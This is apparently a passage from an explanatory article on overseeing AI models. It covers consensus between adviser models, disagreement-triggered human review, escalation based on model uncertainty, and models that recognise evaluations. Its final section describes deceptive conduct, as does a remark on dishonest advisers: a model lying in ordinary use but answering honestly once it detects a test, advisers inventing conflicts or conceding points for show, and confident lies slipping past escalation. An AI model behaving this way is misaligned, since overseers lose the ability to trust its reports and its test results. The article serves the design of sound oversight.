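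Every pair of advisers reached consensus in at least 96% of cases on every question set. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to check the reasoning, but when the advisers agreed, it adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, even though more than a third of those answers were wrong.

How readily each adviser changed its mind helps to explain the errors. From the shares of each kind of move that Jiang and colleagues report, we can calculate how often an adviser gave up its answer in a turn:

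| Adviser | When its answer was wrong | When its answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its agreement with Claude was almost no evidence that its original answer was wrong. Kimi was much more selective, which may be why its pair did better.

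Jiang and colleagues attribute success to well-calibrated advisers, citing a squared error in the advisers' confidence of about 0.1 when they chose the right answer and about 0.5 when they chose the wrong one. But they counted "high" confidence as 0.75, so an adviser that always said "high" would score 0.06 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. GLM's scores were close, at about 0.07 and 0.54, so its stated confidence gave the judge little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

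The advantage over debate also reversed with stronger judges, who did about 3 percentage points better with debate. The study assumes that the advisers are sincere, but a dishonest adviser could list false conflicts, or concede a point to make its final answer look like the result of a fair exchange. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding errors of reasoning than to detecting lies. An overseer who uses it should keep the advisers' first answers and their lists of conflicts, because neither can be recovered from the final consensus.

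### Disagreement as a trigger for human review

Running six tests on every disagreement would take a lot of work. A common shortcut is to have a person check the outputs on which two models disagree and accept the rest.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tried this with eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 pieces of information, such as the type of graft or the number of failures. This took each model around half an hour and cost $3.22 in total. The models gave the same response for 342 items, which would leave 42 for a person to check. Both models were fully correct on only 315 items, so at least 27 of the 342 agreed responses, or 8%, were incomplete or wrong. Most errors were omissions of minor details. Hardly any disagreements were false alarms, since two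 fully correct extractions of the same fact can't conflict.

Whether an 8% error rate is acceptable depends on what an error costs. If p is the chance of an error, L the loss from leaving it in place and c the cost of a check that would find it, a person should check the item when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose a check costs $2. If a missed error costs $20, checking an agreed item saves only $1.60 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. If a missed error costs $100, the check saves $8 on average, and the person should review the agreed items too. Models don't reliably make this trade-off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examined how models decide whether to act or refer a case to someone else, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The thresholds implied by the models' choices varied widely, and neither scale nor architecture predicted them. The models also misjudged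 their own accuracy. Operators should therefore set the threshold themselves.

Items that models agree on can also be wrong much more often than in the surgery study. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

On questions of judgment, disagreement between instances often raises too many false alarms. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five instances of GPT-5.4-Nano decide whether to remove each of 1,000 online comments. Each instance had a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The goal was to find the quarter of comments on which human raters disagreed most. On 762 comments, fewer than four of the five instances agreed. Sending all 762 to a person would produce at least 500 false alarms by this standard, even if they included every comment in that quarter.

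Wawer and Chudziak better predicted which comments would divide people by comparing the instances' written justifications as well as their votes. Comments were most likely to divide people when the instances gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Given one comment that divided people strongly and one that didn't, this method ranked the first higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a measure based only on the votes. The advantage vanished when all five instances had the same prompt, so it came from the assigned perspectives rather than from random draws. The method needs five generated responses per comment, which is wasteful unless the operator wants those responses anyway. They also acknowledge that the justifications can't show why the instances disagree, since a model may invent its reasons after deciding.

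An overseer can also wait to review disagreements until the models have seen each other's answers. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models labeled public comments, read all four labels and then labeled the comments again. People then focused on the comments where the models still differed. This reduces the number of cases to review, but some disagreements may disappear only because one model readily adopts the others' labels, as GPT-4o did.

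The main alternative to using disagreement to decide what people should review is using a model's own uncertainty. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), ranking aviation safety reports by disagreement between predictions from different records of the same event caught more of a model's errors than ranking them by the model's lowest confidence. This held whether people could review 1% of the reports or 30%. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ranking a model's answers by how improbable a second model rated them placed a wrong answer above a right one 73% of the time on a broad knowledge test, compared with 59% when using the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, though, some models' own uncertainty worked better.

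If a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, an overseer can still save money by sending only its uncertain decisions to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, the system that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the better of two responses, and its uncertain decisions went to GPT-6 Astra. Jev sent 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the price. On two harder sets of questions, Jev had to send 74% for the combination to match GPT-6. This method suits disagreements caused by limited reasoning better than those caused by dishonesty, because a confident lie would never reach the stronger judge.

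How much a second model helps may depend on how capable it is. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. One review by a fresh Claude instance and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Reviews by a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude's own.

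Reviewing only disputed items can also bias the corrections. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) checked a set of human labels for word meanings. A panel of models disputed 363 of the labels, and people reviewed those. The paper notes that people could change a label only where the panel had objected, so every correction moved toward a reading that at least one leading model preferred. The corrected labels may therefore overstate the models' accuracy when used as a test. Also reviewing a random sample of undisputed items would let researchers estimate how many errors the panel misses.

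### Models that recognize a test

All six tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use, which is becoming less likely. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

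There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that such awareness increasingly affects tests for deception in particular.

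The incentive test is the most obviously affected, because a model that suspects it is being tested may answer honestly regardless of the commission. But the problem can begin with resampling. Suppose the bank's first instance lied in ordinary use and then recognized the reruns as a test. It would then answer honestly, the disagreement would disappear, and the overseer would attribute the original disagreement to chance.

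In the worked update, suppose a dishonest model recognizes the tests 80% of the time and is honest whenever it does. The chance that its disagreement survives then falls from 0.80 to 0.16. A surviving disagreement would lower the probability of dishonesty from 2% to about 1.5%, instead of raising it to 7% as in the original calculation.

Overseers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work. The bank could rerun real applications through its normal system and vary the commission as it might in practice. It could also compare how often the instances disagree in tests and in ordinary use. If they disagree much more in ordinary use, and mostly in the direction that pays the branch, the model may be behaving better when it thinks someone is checking. The two sets of applications would have to be similar, since harder cases could also produce more disagreement.
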